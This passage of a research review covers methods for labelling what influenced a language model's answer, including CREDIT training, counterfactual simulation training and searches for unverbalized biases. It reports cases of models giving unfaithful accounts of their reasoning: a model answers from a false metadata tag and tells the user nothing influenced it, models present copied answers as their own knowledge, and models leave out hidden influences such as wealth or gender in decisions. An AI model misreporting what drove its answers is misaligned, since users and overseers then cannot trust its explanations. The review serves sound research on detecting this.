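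The most informative comparison was with verbalization fine-tuning, the method of Turpin and colleagues that puts the acknowledgment into the reasoning. After this training, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final answer scored 0.50. The training responses might have caused this gap, because in 59 percent of the influential examples the model's original closing line still read "none". Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training without teaching the model that line, and the scores were 0.73 and 0.50. A model can therefore learn to acknowledge an influence in its reasoning without acknowledging it in its final answer.

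CREDIT has the reverse weakness. The model often drafts the closing line in its reasoning, and after training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26 percent of the responses that contained one, up from 2 percent. In one case, the question's metadata included a tag with the false claim that Ramón Mercader had assassinated Fidel Castro. The model gave that answer and, in its reasoning, drafted a line crediting the tag, but the line shown to the user read "none".

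These scores also partly reflect an easy shortcut, which is to label the suggestion influential whenever the answer matches it. The shortcut scores 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions, because a model rarely reaches the same wrong answer by itself. It is useless among answers that match the suggestion, where it labels every suggestion influential and so scores 0.50. On those answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, and the other two main models reached 0.82 and 0.74. CREDIT also beat a control based on asking the untrained model whether it knows the answer, with "no" counted as a sign of influence. On the fresh questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.80 and the control 0.66, even though the control's threshold was tuned on the test questions.

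Across all the types of information tested, the trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 responses. Annotators examined 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model had credited information it did not need. In 32 of the omissions, it had presented an answer taken from the input as its own knowledge, often with an argument to support it. Eight of the 100 labels looked doubtful. For example, the matching step had treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers, which made an unnecessary suggestion look influential.

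### What carries over to other information

For tool outputs, which were part of the training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.84. Its score also rose on two types of information not included in training, from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in question metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for answers from a user who claims to be a professor. Both of these gains shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08 when the information was worded differently. The untrained model often copied the metadata tag into its closing line, and counting that as an attribution halves the metadata gain.

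Training hardly improved how often the model credited notes in the system prompt, where a developer's standing instructions go. When such a note stated the answer neutrally, the trained model almost always followed it but credited it in only 2 percent of the cases where it influenced the answer.

Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. In 63 of 75 validation cases where a tool output had decided the answer, the model wrote "none". It had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. Training on a single kind of planted cue can therefore worsen a model's reports about other influences.

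Zhou and colleagues also tested longer passages from FaithEval, a benchmark of science questions paired with text that argues for a wrong answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98 percent of cases where it mattered and 65 percent of cases where it did not. After training with CREDIT, those figures were 86 to 92 percent and 21 to 38 percent, depending on the training run. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, whereas training on suggestions alone lowered it to 0.56.

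When a prompt contained two pieces that supported different answers, CREDIT raised the three main models from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79, but simply crediting whichever piece the answer matched scored higher, at 0.82 to 0.96. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen models credited it only 8 to 9 percent of the time.

### How much of this is unplanted

Nearly all of these pieces were planted cues. The experimenters wrote them from templates to point to an answer they already knew, except for FaithEval's passages, which a language model wrote to support a chosen answer. The RAMDocs benchmark mixes retrieved documents with misinformation, but the misinformation was influential in only five to eight cases, too few to score. CREDIT shows that a model can learn from labels made by withholding a piece, but not that this works when nobody knows in advance which answer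 the piece supports.

Suppose a user uploads three market reports and asks for a summary. Applying CREDIT's rule would first require extracting the claims each report supports, choosing which claim in the summary to track, and deciding when two differently worded summaries make the same claim. Zhou and colleagues list extracting each piece's answer as a requirement for open-ended text. Matching claims would also be harder than matching short trivia answers, which already caused some of the doubtful labels.

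Removal does not require a planted answer. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a search agent, a model that issues a query, reads the results and decides what to search for next. For 1,000 questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 observations. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage naming the governor, Linda Lingle, and used her name in its next search. The passage does not include her party, so a model that reads only the question and that passage cannot answer. But without the passage, the agent would not know whose party to look up.

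By their measure, 35.7 percent of the documents helped the run but were no use to a model reading them alone. The measure combines the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns, so many of these documents may have saved a search without changing the answer. Each deletion also had only one replay, with sampling switched off, so some of the effects may be ones that any small change would have caused. The Hawaii case still shows that labelling a document in an agent's run requires rerunning everything that followed it, because rerunning only the last step would leave Lingle's name in the later searches.

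### Two passages that each suffice

Suppose a model must say when a bridge opened, and passages A and B both give the year as 1932. The first column below shows how often it might answer "1932" in this case. The second column is for a case where A says that the bridge opened in the same year as the railway station and B says when the station opened, so the model has to combine them. The third is for a case where the model already knew the year.

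| Passages in the prompt | Either suffices | Both needed | Model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| A only | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| B only | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| A and B | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If either passage is enough to produce the answer, removing only one changes nothing, because the other remains. CREDIT's rule would label each passage non-influential 98.7 percent of the time, so the corrected line would nearly always read "RELIED ON: none", even though removing both passages lowers the rate by 85 points. Training on these labels would teach the model to tell users that it had answered from its own knowledge.

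If both passages are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 85 points, and single removals correctly identify both. A test that adds one piece at a time to the bare question would find neither. Running all four versions gives a measure of how the pieces interact:

interaction = p(A and B) − p(A only) − p(B only) + p(neither)

The interaction between the two passages is −85 points when either passage suffices, +85 when both are needed, and 0 when the model already knows the answer. Estimating it takes more runs than estimating a single influence, because it combines four rates, each with its own sampling error. With 10 runs per version, its standard error can reach 32 points.

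Redundancy of this kind is common in ordinary documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked 154 questions from a benchmark of long reports, papers and slides. For about a fifth of the questions, and about half of those on financial reports, the document stated a needed fact somewhere besides the marked source. They then covered parts of the pages with grey boxes and asked four models to answer again. When the pages contained another copy of the fact, 76 to 94 percent of correct answers stayed correct after the marked source was covered, but only 20 to 53 percent did after every known copy was covered. These figures come from just 25 to 32 answers per model, on pages chosen to include a copy, but the gap is large for all four models.

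Removing all the copies together therefore helps, if someone can find them. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact, search the document for text that might restate it, and confirm each match. Covering the confirmed copies closed 78 percent of the gap between covering one source and covering every annotated copy. A cruder rule, which covers every block containing the key number or phrase, removed the fact more thoroughly but covered three times the area. It also changed the outcome for 9.5 percent of correctly answered questions whose fact had no copy, compared with 3.3 percent for the model's search.

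Even a perfect joint removal shows only that the answer depends on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it cannot show which copy the model read. An accurate closing line for the bridge example would be that the answer relied on the date in the passages and that either passage would have been enough, which a yes-or-no label for each passage cannot express.

With only two inputs, one can run every combination. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models that read both text and images each input alone and then both together. An input counts as sufficient if it reproduces the joint answer on its own, so there are four possible verdicts for each case: the text sufficed, the image sufficed, either sufficed, or both were needed. When models judged film genres from a plot summary and a poster, both inputs were needed in 38 percent of cases,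 but the models' own accounts implied this in only 14 percent. For mathematical problems given once as text and once as an equivalent image, the models claimed that either version was enough far more often than their behaviour supported. The design has no run with neither input, so it cannot distinguish cases where either input suffices from cases where the model would have given the same answer without them. This matters little for a film the model knows nothing about, but it matters a great deal for trivia, which the model may already know.

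Longer prompts need a search, such as the one in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026). It hides each word or sentence separately, then larger and larger groups, to find the smallest sets whose removal brings some property of the output below a threshold. In the bridge example, this would eventually find A and B as a pair. The method needs no known answer either, because a classifier scores the output for a property such as political slant. But most of the paper's tests used only 10 runs, so an irrelevant word could look like a cause, and the explanations would need checking with fresh runs.

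### Passages that confirm what the model already knows

Reinforcement is harder to detect than redundancy between passages, because the second source is the model's memory, which nobody can delete. Running each version more times is sometimes enough. If a passage raises the rate of an answer from 75 to 100 percent, CREDIT's rule will usually classify it as non-influential, but 30 runs per version would normally reveal the difference. More runs will not help if the rate is 100 percent both with and without the passage.

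Reruns without a passage show whether the model usually needs it, but the model may still have used it in a particular response. The annotators who reviewed CREDIT's errors found a case in which the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in a question and followed a search result. The model gave the same answer in three of four reruns without that result, so the rule labelled its acknowledgment of the result a false attribution, even though the acknowledgment described that response better than the label did.

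If a model can answer from memory, deleting a retrieved passage may not change its answer even when it used the passage. Replacing a fact in the passage with a false one can reveal that use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced the number throughout the passages with a false value and asked again. If the model repeated the false value, they concluded that it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, that it had used its memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without the passages, so deleting the passages would have suggested that they had no influence. In 191 of those cases, however, the model followed the altered text.

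This is evidence that the passages could override memory, but it does not prove that the model was reading from them when the two agreed. It does show that deleting passages reveals little about whether it was. Abbas and colleagues scored each answer by how much less likely it became when they removed a passage, and tested whether the score could separate answers taken from the passages from answers taken from memory. Given one answer of each kind, the score ranked them correctly 54 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

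The label depends partly on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers attributed to memory rose from 4.6 percent when the false year was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, disputed the source in about a quarter of cases. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the body of each passage but not its title. A title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the true year, and answers read from the title were counted as memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

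### What to put in the gap

Removing part of an input can change a model's answer even when that part was irrelevant. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of an image classifier that detected a brain tumour in an intact scan but answered "healthy" when black squares covered unimportant areas and left the tumour visible. The model had not been trained on such images, and its errors tended towards one answer. They call this missingness bias and also study it in a language model answering medical exam questions with some words blanked out.

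The choice of filler can affect the result more than the passage it replaces. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid a random text passage in two ways and measured how much less likely the model's original response became. Replacing the passage with the same number of blank tokens lowered the response's log-probability by 0.03 per token, making each token about 3 percent less likely. Replacing every token in the passage with the same average internal vector lowered it by 1.70, making each token more than five times less likely, whichever passage was hidden. The second method would therefore make every passage seem crucial.

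Plain deletion avoids strange filler, but the rest of the prompt may reveal that something is missing. A question that begins "According to the report below" makes little sense without a report. When Javadov and colleagues withhold an input, they also remove it from the task description, so the prompt never mentions anything missing. Goethals and colleagues usually replace words with underscores, which keeps the sentence's structure but shows the model that something is hidden. These methods create different counterfactual inputs, so an influence label should record which one produced it.

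There may be no neutral way to remove or replace a tool output. Deleting it leaves a request with no reply, while replacing it with "no results found" gives the model evidence about the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* lists tool outputs inside an agent's run, system prompts and conversation histories as inputs that cannot be removed without changing the task. For a similar reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) has the system generate a step again rather than removing it from the agent's run. This keeps the run natural but measures whether that particular step mattered compared with others the agent might have taken. If every new attempt retrieves the same fact, the step will appear to have no influence.

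Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's scores afterwards with a simple linear adjustment, fitted so that predictions on inputs with random gaps match those on intact inputs. This can remove a general drift towards "healthy", but it is risky for influence labels because pulling answers back to the original could also hide some real effects of removal.

A safer check is to also remove something irrelevant of the same size and compare the results. Yuan and colleagues found that covering random lines of equal area made 4 to 10 percent of correct answers wrong, far fewer than covering every copy of the fact. But this control corrects only for damage caused by the removal. *SELD* (2026), a study of evidence lost when software shortens a prompt, deleted a key sentence and, separately, a control sentence of equal length. In 63 to 78 percent of pairs, neither deletion changed the answer, so comparing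 the answers could not show which sentence carried the evidence.

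## Edits written by a language model: related questions and concept changes

A second language model can write the counterfactual input when the original has no separate parts to remove. In a loan application written as a single paragraph, for example, the applicant's gender may show only in a first name and a few pronouns, and the formality of the writing affects every sentence. The second model can write a related question, to test whether the first model's answer to it can be predicted from the explanation of its original answer. It can also rewrite the prompt to change a single concept, such as the applicant's gender, and keep everything else the same.

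### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts use a second model, the simulator, to test whether a model's reasoning helps predict its answer to a changed prompt. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, rewards this property, which is known as counterfactual simulatability. If a cue was planted, the changed prompt is the same question without the cue; otherwise, a language model has to write a related question.

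That language model receives a question, the trained model's answer, and six examples of how to turn one question into another. One example turns a question about which organisms appear first after a forest fire into one about which appear last. Another replaces salt water with the atmosphere of Venus. Hase and Potts keep a new question only if the simulator's own answer differs from the trained model's, and they allow ten attempts to find one. Without this filter, the simulator could often predict the trained model's answer just by answering the question correctly.

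The trained model then answers both questions. It answers the original 16 times, giving 16 samples of reasoning to choose from. The simulator reads each sample separately, along with the original question and answer, and the sample passes if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to the new question.

In one case, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was asked whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. It said no, because he might be on a street. The related question put him on a mountain trail. Based on the model's stated reason, the simulator predicted yes, but the model said no again. After training, the model's reason was that the man could be standing, which led the simulator to correctly predict the second no.

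If none of the 16 samples passes, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. It is given both questions and both answers, must keep the original answer, and may not refer to the related question. It has ten attempts to produce reasoning from which the simulator predicts correctly. With planted cues, nearly every rewrite succeeds because the rewriter can write that the cue changed the answer. With related questions, success levels off at 70 to 80 percent, and in the first round it may be closer to half.

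The last step is training on pairs of texts. Let r⁺ be reasoning that passed and r⁻ reasoning that failed, with answers y⁺ and y⁻ to the question x. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term makes the successful text more likely and the second makes the failed text less likely. λ is 0.4, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. As written, the second term is close to zero for any long text, because the probability of writing exactly those words is tiny. That may be why changing λ from 0.1 to 1 made little difference in early tests. The cycle of sampling, scoring, rewriting and training runs for up to six rounds.

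The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. When cues are planted, the reasoning usually makes a difference only if the cue changed the answer, so a high weight has the side effect of training the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate at which larger models followed cues roughly constant.

### How much of the gain came from better reasoning

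A simulator can often predict the second answer from the first answer alone. Hase and Potts therefore also run the simulator without the reasoning, as an outcome-only baseline. The reasoning is useful only to the extent that it improves the simulator's predictions over this baseline.

With planted cues, the score with reasoning rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets while the baseline stayed flat, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the model wrote. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like the hiking example, the simulator's detection rate for influential cues rose from 12 to 87 percent, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent.

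With related questions, part of the 2-point gain did not come from better reasoning. The baseline also rose on the datasets of everyday moral judgements and legal questions, because the model's answers had become easier to guess. Its explanations there had not become more informative. The reasoning improved on SNLI, where its advantage over the baseline grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on questions about whether a justification is reasonable, where it grew from 1.5 to 3. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, both scores fell slightly. Better reasoning therefore accounts for about 1 to 1.5 points on SNLI and the justification questions, and for little or nothing on the other datasets.

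More consistent answers may be worth having, but they change the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to describe. Anyone who reported only the simulator's accuracy would count the added consistency as a gain in faithfulness.

### What the model would have to guess

The gain may be small partly because the model cannot tell which of its reasons the related question will test. Hase and Potts found evidence for this when they reversed the planted-cue experiment. The model saw the question without a cue, and the simulator had to predict its answer to the version with one. To help the simulator, the model had to describe how it would react to a cue that was not in its prompt. It learned to do so, but at test time it had to guess which cue to discuss. For example, reasoning about a comment in the answer key does not help the simulator if the other version quotes a professor.

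The model is in much the same position with related questions. A question related to the hiking one could have changed the man's location, his clothes or the objects on the ground, and no short explanation covers them all. One response from a trained model shows how a model might adapt. The question was whether a parent could justify not taking a son camping "because he knows how to swim". The model remarked in its reasoning that lacking this skill would not matter either. The remark helped the simulator with the related question, about a son who cannot swim, but it was an odd addition to the original answer.

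Models trained on planted cues did not become more predictable on related questions, and models trained on related questions did not become more predictable on planted cues. Training on planted cues did transfer well between datasets. A small model trained on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But training helped less with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained a model on these cues, it fitted the training examples perfectly, but its test score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues that argue for an option.

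Unlike the labels in the earlier sections, these labels also apply to the explanation as a whole. A related question usually changes several things at once, so a wrong prediction shows that the explanation misled the simulator, but not which factor it left out or wrongly credited. To label a factor, the second model has to change only that factor.

### Searching for hidden concepts

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of edit. Their pipeline looks for concepts that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as grounds in its reasoning. They call these unverbalized biases, and by "bias" they mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

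The search starts from a set of inputs such as loan applications. A program sorts them into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, without seeing the decisions. For each concept, o3 also writes an instruction for adding it, another for removing it, and a short guide to recognising it in the reasoning. A cheaper model then follows the instructions to write two versions of each application, for example one from Christopher and one from Christina.

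Before testing, Arcuschin and colleagues discard concepts that the model cites in more than 30 percent of its ordinary responses. They then run the model once on each version of 200 applications, and double the number of applications at each further stage.

Only pairs with different decisions, called discordant pairs, help to show which way a concept pushes. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model approves 70 applications only with the concept and 30 only without it. The effect is

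(70 − 30) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points

If the concept had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go in either direction. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 70 to 30, that is about once in 13,000 times.

Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms from testing many concepts. It divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of concepts, so with 80 concepts, each would need a p-value below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006.

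Checking the results after every stage also invites false alarms, since each look is another opportunity for luck. The pipeline therefore demands far stronger evidence early on. If α is the corrected threshold and z the matching cut-off on the normal curve, then after a fraction t of the data the threshold is

2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example with 80 concepts, a result halfway through would need a probability below about one in 750,000 to end the test. Concepts can also drop out early. If simulation gives a concept less than a 1 percent chance of ever reaching significance, the pipeline abandons it. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the cost.

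### Recognising an acknowledgment without a fixed phrase

Researchers cannot prepare a keyword list for a concept that a model has only just proposed, because the reasoning might use "her", "the applicant's background" or no recognisable term. Arcuschin and colleagues instead give the recognition guide and the response to GPT-5-mini, which decides whether the reasoning uses the concept as a justification. Copying a name from the application does not count. They apply this check to discordant pairs and drop the concept if more than 30 percent of the responses cite it.

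Two of the researchers tested this judge by labelling 100 responses by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with their consensus 84 percent of the time, and the best two of the eight judges reached 90 percent. GPT-5-mini was wrong in 10 percent of the cases that the humans found clear and 33 percent of those they found uncertain. The judges tended to treat any mention of a loan's purpose as a reason for the decision and sometimes missed a stated preference for applicants from a particular academic field.

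Errors of this size matter little for deciding whether a concept's citation rate is above or below 30 percent, because most concepts are far from that threshold. Only 8 percent of those checked on discordant pairs had citation rates between 20 and 40 percent. The errors matter more in a training set, where each wrong verdict becomes a wrong example.

Statements that dismiss a concept are harder to classify. The definition in *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts saying that a concept was "not a factor" as citing it. Yet when a response from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast described an applicant's heritage as irrelevant to the loan, Arcuschin and colleagues treated the judge's "cited" verdict as an error. If the heritage did affect the decision, the dismissal is worse than not mentioning it, because it is false. Filtering it out as an acknowledgment would hide a false explanation, and using it as a positive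 example would teach a model to give false explanations.

The judge also misses proxies. A model that praises an activity associated with one group, without naming the group, passes as silent.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 inputs per task. They found 52 unverbalized biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6. Some are near-duplicates, since the hiring results alone include six ways of varying gender. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

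When no cue has been planted, the more interesting findings are the influences nobody had asked about. Fluency in Spanish made QwQ-32B 4 percentage points more likely to grant an applicant an interview, for a job that did not require Spanish. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the application was in formal English.

Most concepts were excluded because the model's reasoning cited them. In GPT-4.1's loan test, this removed 129 of 152 concepts. Another 21 showed no significant effect, and 2 remained. Whether a model mentions a concept depends on the task. Good English was a hidden influence on some models' loan decisions. In a hiring test, it shifted decisions by 21.5 points, but 79 percent of the responses cited it.

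A comparison of two models with the same base casts doubt on how well results with planted cues apply to natural influences. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59 percent of the time, against 7 percent for ordinary models. In loan decisions, however, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and its ordinary counterpart Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each had three unverbalized biases. Both cited about 97 percent of the concepts that significantly affected their decisions. That percentage is weak evidence about subtle influences, since many of the concepts are ordinary lending criteria that any model would discuss. Still, it gives no sign that reasoning training made the model more likely to acknowledge natural influences.

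The pipeline's own accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows all the real biases. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore planted some by instructing a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and either hide this or admit it. The pipeline found 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 admitted ones. In all six misses, the judge had mistaken ordinary financial reasoning for a citation. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, since each planted concept was already on the list to be tested, whereas a real search doesn't test concepts that o3 never proposes.

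Together, the experiments took 3.9 million requests to language models and cost $5,043, or about $97 per bias. Running the models on the edited inputs accounted for roughly 70 percent of that.

A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, which appears to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the interval formula treats the two approval rates as if they came from separate groups of applicants. It ignores the pairing that allows McNemar's test to detect such small effects.

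### Why a proven bias does not label a single decision

One of the discordant pairs looks like an ideal training example. An applicant with perfect grades, a modest test score and a lawn care business applied to a selective university. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the applicant as Christopher Taylor, calling the score "not competitive", but admitted the same applicant as Christina Taylor, citing her "truly impressive entrepreneurial spirit". Across 1,290 applications, being female raised the admission rate by 4.3 percentage points. A labeller might be tempted to mark the response to Christina as an omission and rewrite it to say that her gender tipped the decision.

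The experiment does not justify that label. The model answered each version once, and a second run on Christopher's application might have admitted him. Across the study, the two answers differed in 5 to 20 percent of pairs, but the net effects were 1.5 to 6 points, so many pairs flipped against the bias.

Three hypothetical models show how little the totals reveal about single cases. Each would produce the 70-to-30 split from the earlier example, or something very close to it:

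| What the concept does in 1,000 applications | Approved only with it | Approved only without it | Applications where it moves the approval rate by 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of approval from 40% to 60% in 200 borderline cases | 72 | 32 | 0 |
| Turns 40 certain rejections into certain approvals, while 120 other cases are coin tosses with or without it | 70 | 30 | 40 |
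| Decides 70 cases in the applicant's favour and 30 against | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If 50 points is the threshold for an influence label, the right number of labels is 0, 40 or 100, depending on the model. In the second row, the concept had no effect on 30 of the 70 applications that were approved only with it. Training the model to admit bias in all 70 would therefore teach it to make false attributions in 43 percent of them. McNemar's test cannot distinguish the rows, even with a larger sample of applications, as long as the model answers each version only once.

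Arcuschin and colleagues write that a 3 percent effect means about 30 decisions per 1,000 are influenced. That is a fair estimate of the net change in approvals, but it does not show which decisions were influenced. The verdict "unverbalized" cannot label individual responses either, because a concept can count as unverbalized even if nearly a third of the relevant responses cite it.

The results can still help an investigator choose what to test. A population search can reduce 150 candidate concepts to two or three, and the investigator can then resample both versions of a particular application to see whether the concept mattered there. The results also support statements about a model's general tendencies. For the model that judged the Taylors, "My admissions decisions lean slightly towards women" would be accurate on every application, even where gender made no difference, but it would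 reveal little about why Christopher was rejected.

### Estimating the effect on one question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure influence separately for each question, because they expect an explanation to describe the decision at hand and not an average over similar ones. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one of them is missing or has another value. The model under study answers every version 50 times. For each concept, two numbers follow:

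effect = average of KL(answers to an edited version ‖ answers to the original)

citation rate = share of explanations implying that the concept mattered

The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these numbers across its concepts. The score is high when the explanations cite influential concepts often and other concepts rarely. GPT-4o also judges the explanations, including those for the edited versions.

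One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The models had to say which man is generally incompetent, and all three nearly always chose "undetermined". The table gives each concept's effect, followed by its citation rate.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
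| What each man was doing | 0.37, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, cited 2% | 0.03, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, cited 2% | 0.64, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers most, but its explanations never cited it. They always cited the men's tasks, which had little effect. When the question left out the men's wealth, GPT-4o often named the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues interpret this as the effect of safety training, with the mention of a social group making the model decline to choose, although its explanation cited only the ambiguity of the question. Earlier researchers had used the dataset to look for concealed prejudice, and this kind of concealed caution was a new finding.

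The score would make a poor training target. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it almost never mentioned wealth, because it cited the concept with the largest effect. The two numbers behind the score are more useful, since they separate omissions from false attributions. In a medical exam question about a teenager who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32, but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

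This precision requires many responses. GPT-4o found nine concepts in the cheerleader question, which gives ten versions, the original and one with each concept removed. Running each version 50 times takes 500 responses. Matton and colleagues therefore tested only 30 questions from each of two datasets, and the uncertainty is large. For the bake sale, GPT-3.5's score of 0.72 has a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.

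To get less noisy estimates from the same runs, the method fits one statistical model to the whole dataset. The model assumes that concepts of the same type, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across questions, though the direction may differ. This means that the estimate for each question is partly influenced by the other questions. If identity matters in most questions, its estimated effect will be pulled upwards for a question where it doesn't matter. With 50 runs per version the pull may be small, but it could change a borderline label.

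### Edits that change more than one thing

All these measurements depend on the second model changing only what it was told to change. Matton and colleagues published examples in which GPT-4o failed to do this. When asked to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, it swapped the two people entirely, so their genders changed too. When asked to remove a patient's gender, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his". In another case, it removed the ultrasound result that revealed a growth but left the phrase "this adnexal mass" in the question.

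These mistakes affect a label in different ways. An incomplete edit leaves the factor in place and can make it seem to have no influence. An edit that changes too much can make another factor's influence look like this one's. An incoherent prompt can change the answer because it makes no sense.

Sometimes no edit could succeed, because the concepts overlap. For a patient with a heart attack, GPT-4o listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts even though their content was the same, so removing either one properly means removing both.

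Arcuschin and colleagues screen for such problems with a judge model, which rates up to 100 pairs per concept. A concept passes only if at least three quarters of its rated pairs change nothing else, apart from trivial differences in wording. The screen removed 42 percent of all concepts and 65 percent of those in hiring. Résumé length failed because the shorter versions had lost achievements as well as words, and age failed because the older candidates also had more experience. For school prestige, the editor changed the level of degree too, giving one candidate a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other a two-year degree from a community college. Simple facts such as income or debt passed easily. The screen therefore tends to remove the vague, pervasive qualities that are hardest to study by other means.

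It also lets through some edits that change more than one thing. Formal tone passed, but in the published example the casual applicant wants $73,937 to relax and have "some great times", while the formal one wants a vacation for "my family and me". The model might have favoured the formal application because it mentions family rather than because of its tone.

Comparing two edited versions with each other also leaves out the original prompt. In one test of racially associated names, the original résumé belonged to Geoffrey Sullivan, and the two edited versions belonged to Keisha and Emily Sullivan. The pair isolates race reasonably well, but both candidates are now women. The test therefore compares two prompts that nobody submitted, and a label for Geoffrey's résumé would need a comparison that includes it.

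A clean edit can still carry two meanings. Adding "fluent in Spanish" to a résumé changes one line, but it may suggest both a skill and an ethnic background. To separate the two, Arcuschin and colleagues also tested French, German and Mandarin, on 200 résumés each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models, while French and German had effects close to zero in most. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one. This hints that ethnicity plays a part, but none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the one with the original Spanish bias.

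## Searching for the causes of unexpected behaviour in real conversations

In an ordinary chatbot conversation, investigators have no short list of concepts to test and no accept-or-reject decision to track. Most random edits to the prompt are uninformative, because the output usually stays the same, and when it does change, the reason is often obvious. For example, replacing "France" with "Germany" in a question about a capital city changes the answer from Paris to Berlin.

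Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into test questions for 75 models, keeping only the 5 percent of insertions that sounded most natural. Most had little effect on the models' answers. On a dataset where the model must identify which of two sentences defies common sense, only 1.4 percent of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

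In rare cases, inserting a random word can reveal an influence that the model's explanation leaves out. One text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. Asked whether the man was outdoors, the same model gave a 99.8 percent probability that the text left this open. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model gave a 93.8 percent probability that he was outdoors, and its explanation cited only the sweeping. But random insertion is a slow way to find such cases, and training on them may not carry over to other factors. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for correctly reporting the influence of random words, and this improved reporting of the influence of users' suggested answers only weakly in a Llama model and not at all in a Qwen model.

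Karvonen and colleagues work in the opposite direction, first looking for a strange behaviour and then searching for the edit that removes it. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produced the case of the comedy that turned into a story of psychological decline.

### From a strange answer to a measured cause

In another case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was given a 50-line animation script to explain. The script's randomNum function has two parameters, named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

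CHIVE found this error by sampling a target model's answers to thousands of prompts, 10 or 30 times each. About 91 percent of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve tools or a developer's standing instructions. Because WildChat contains many near-identical automated requests, Karvonen and colleagues keep at most five prompts from any group with the same opening. In the main experiments, the target models answer without a chain of thought.

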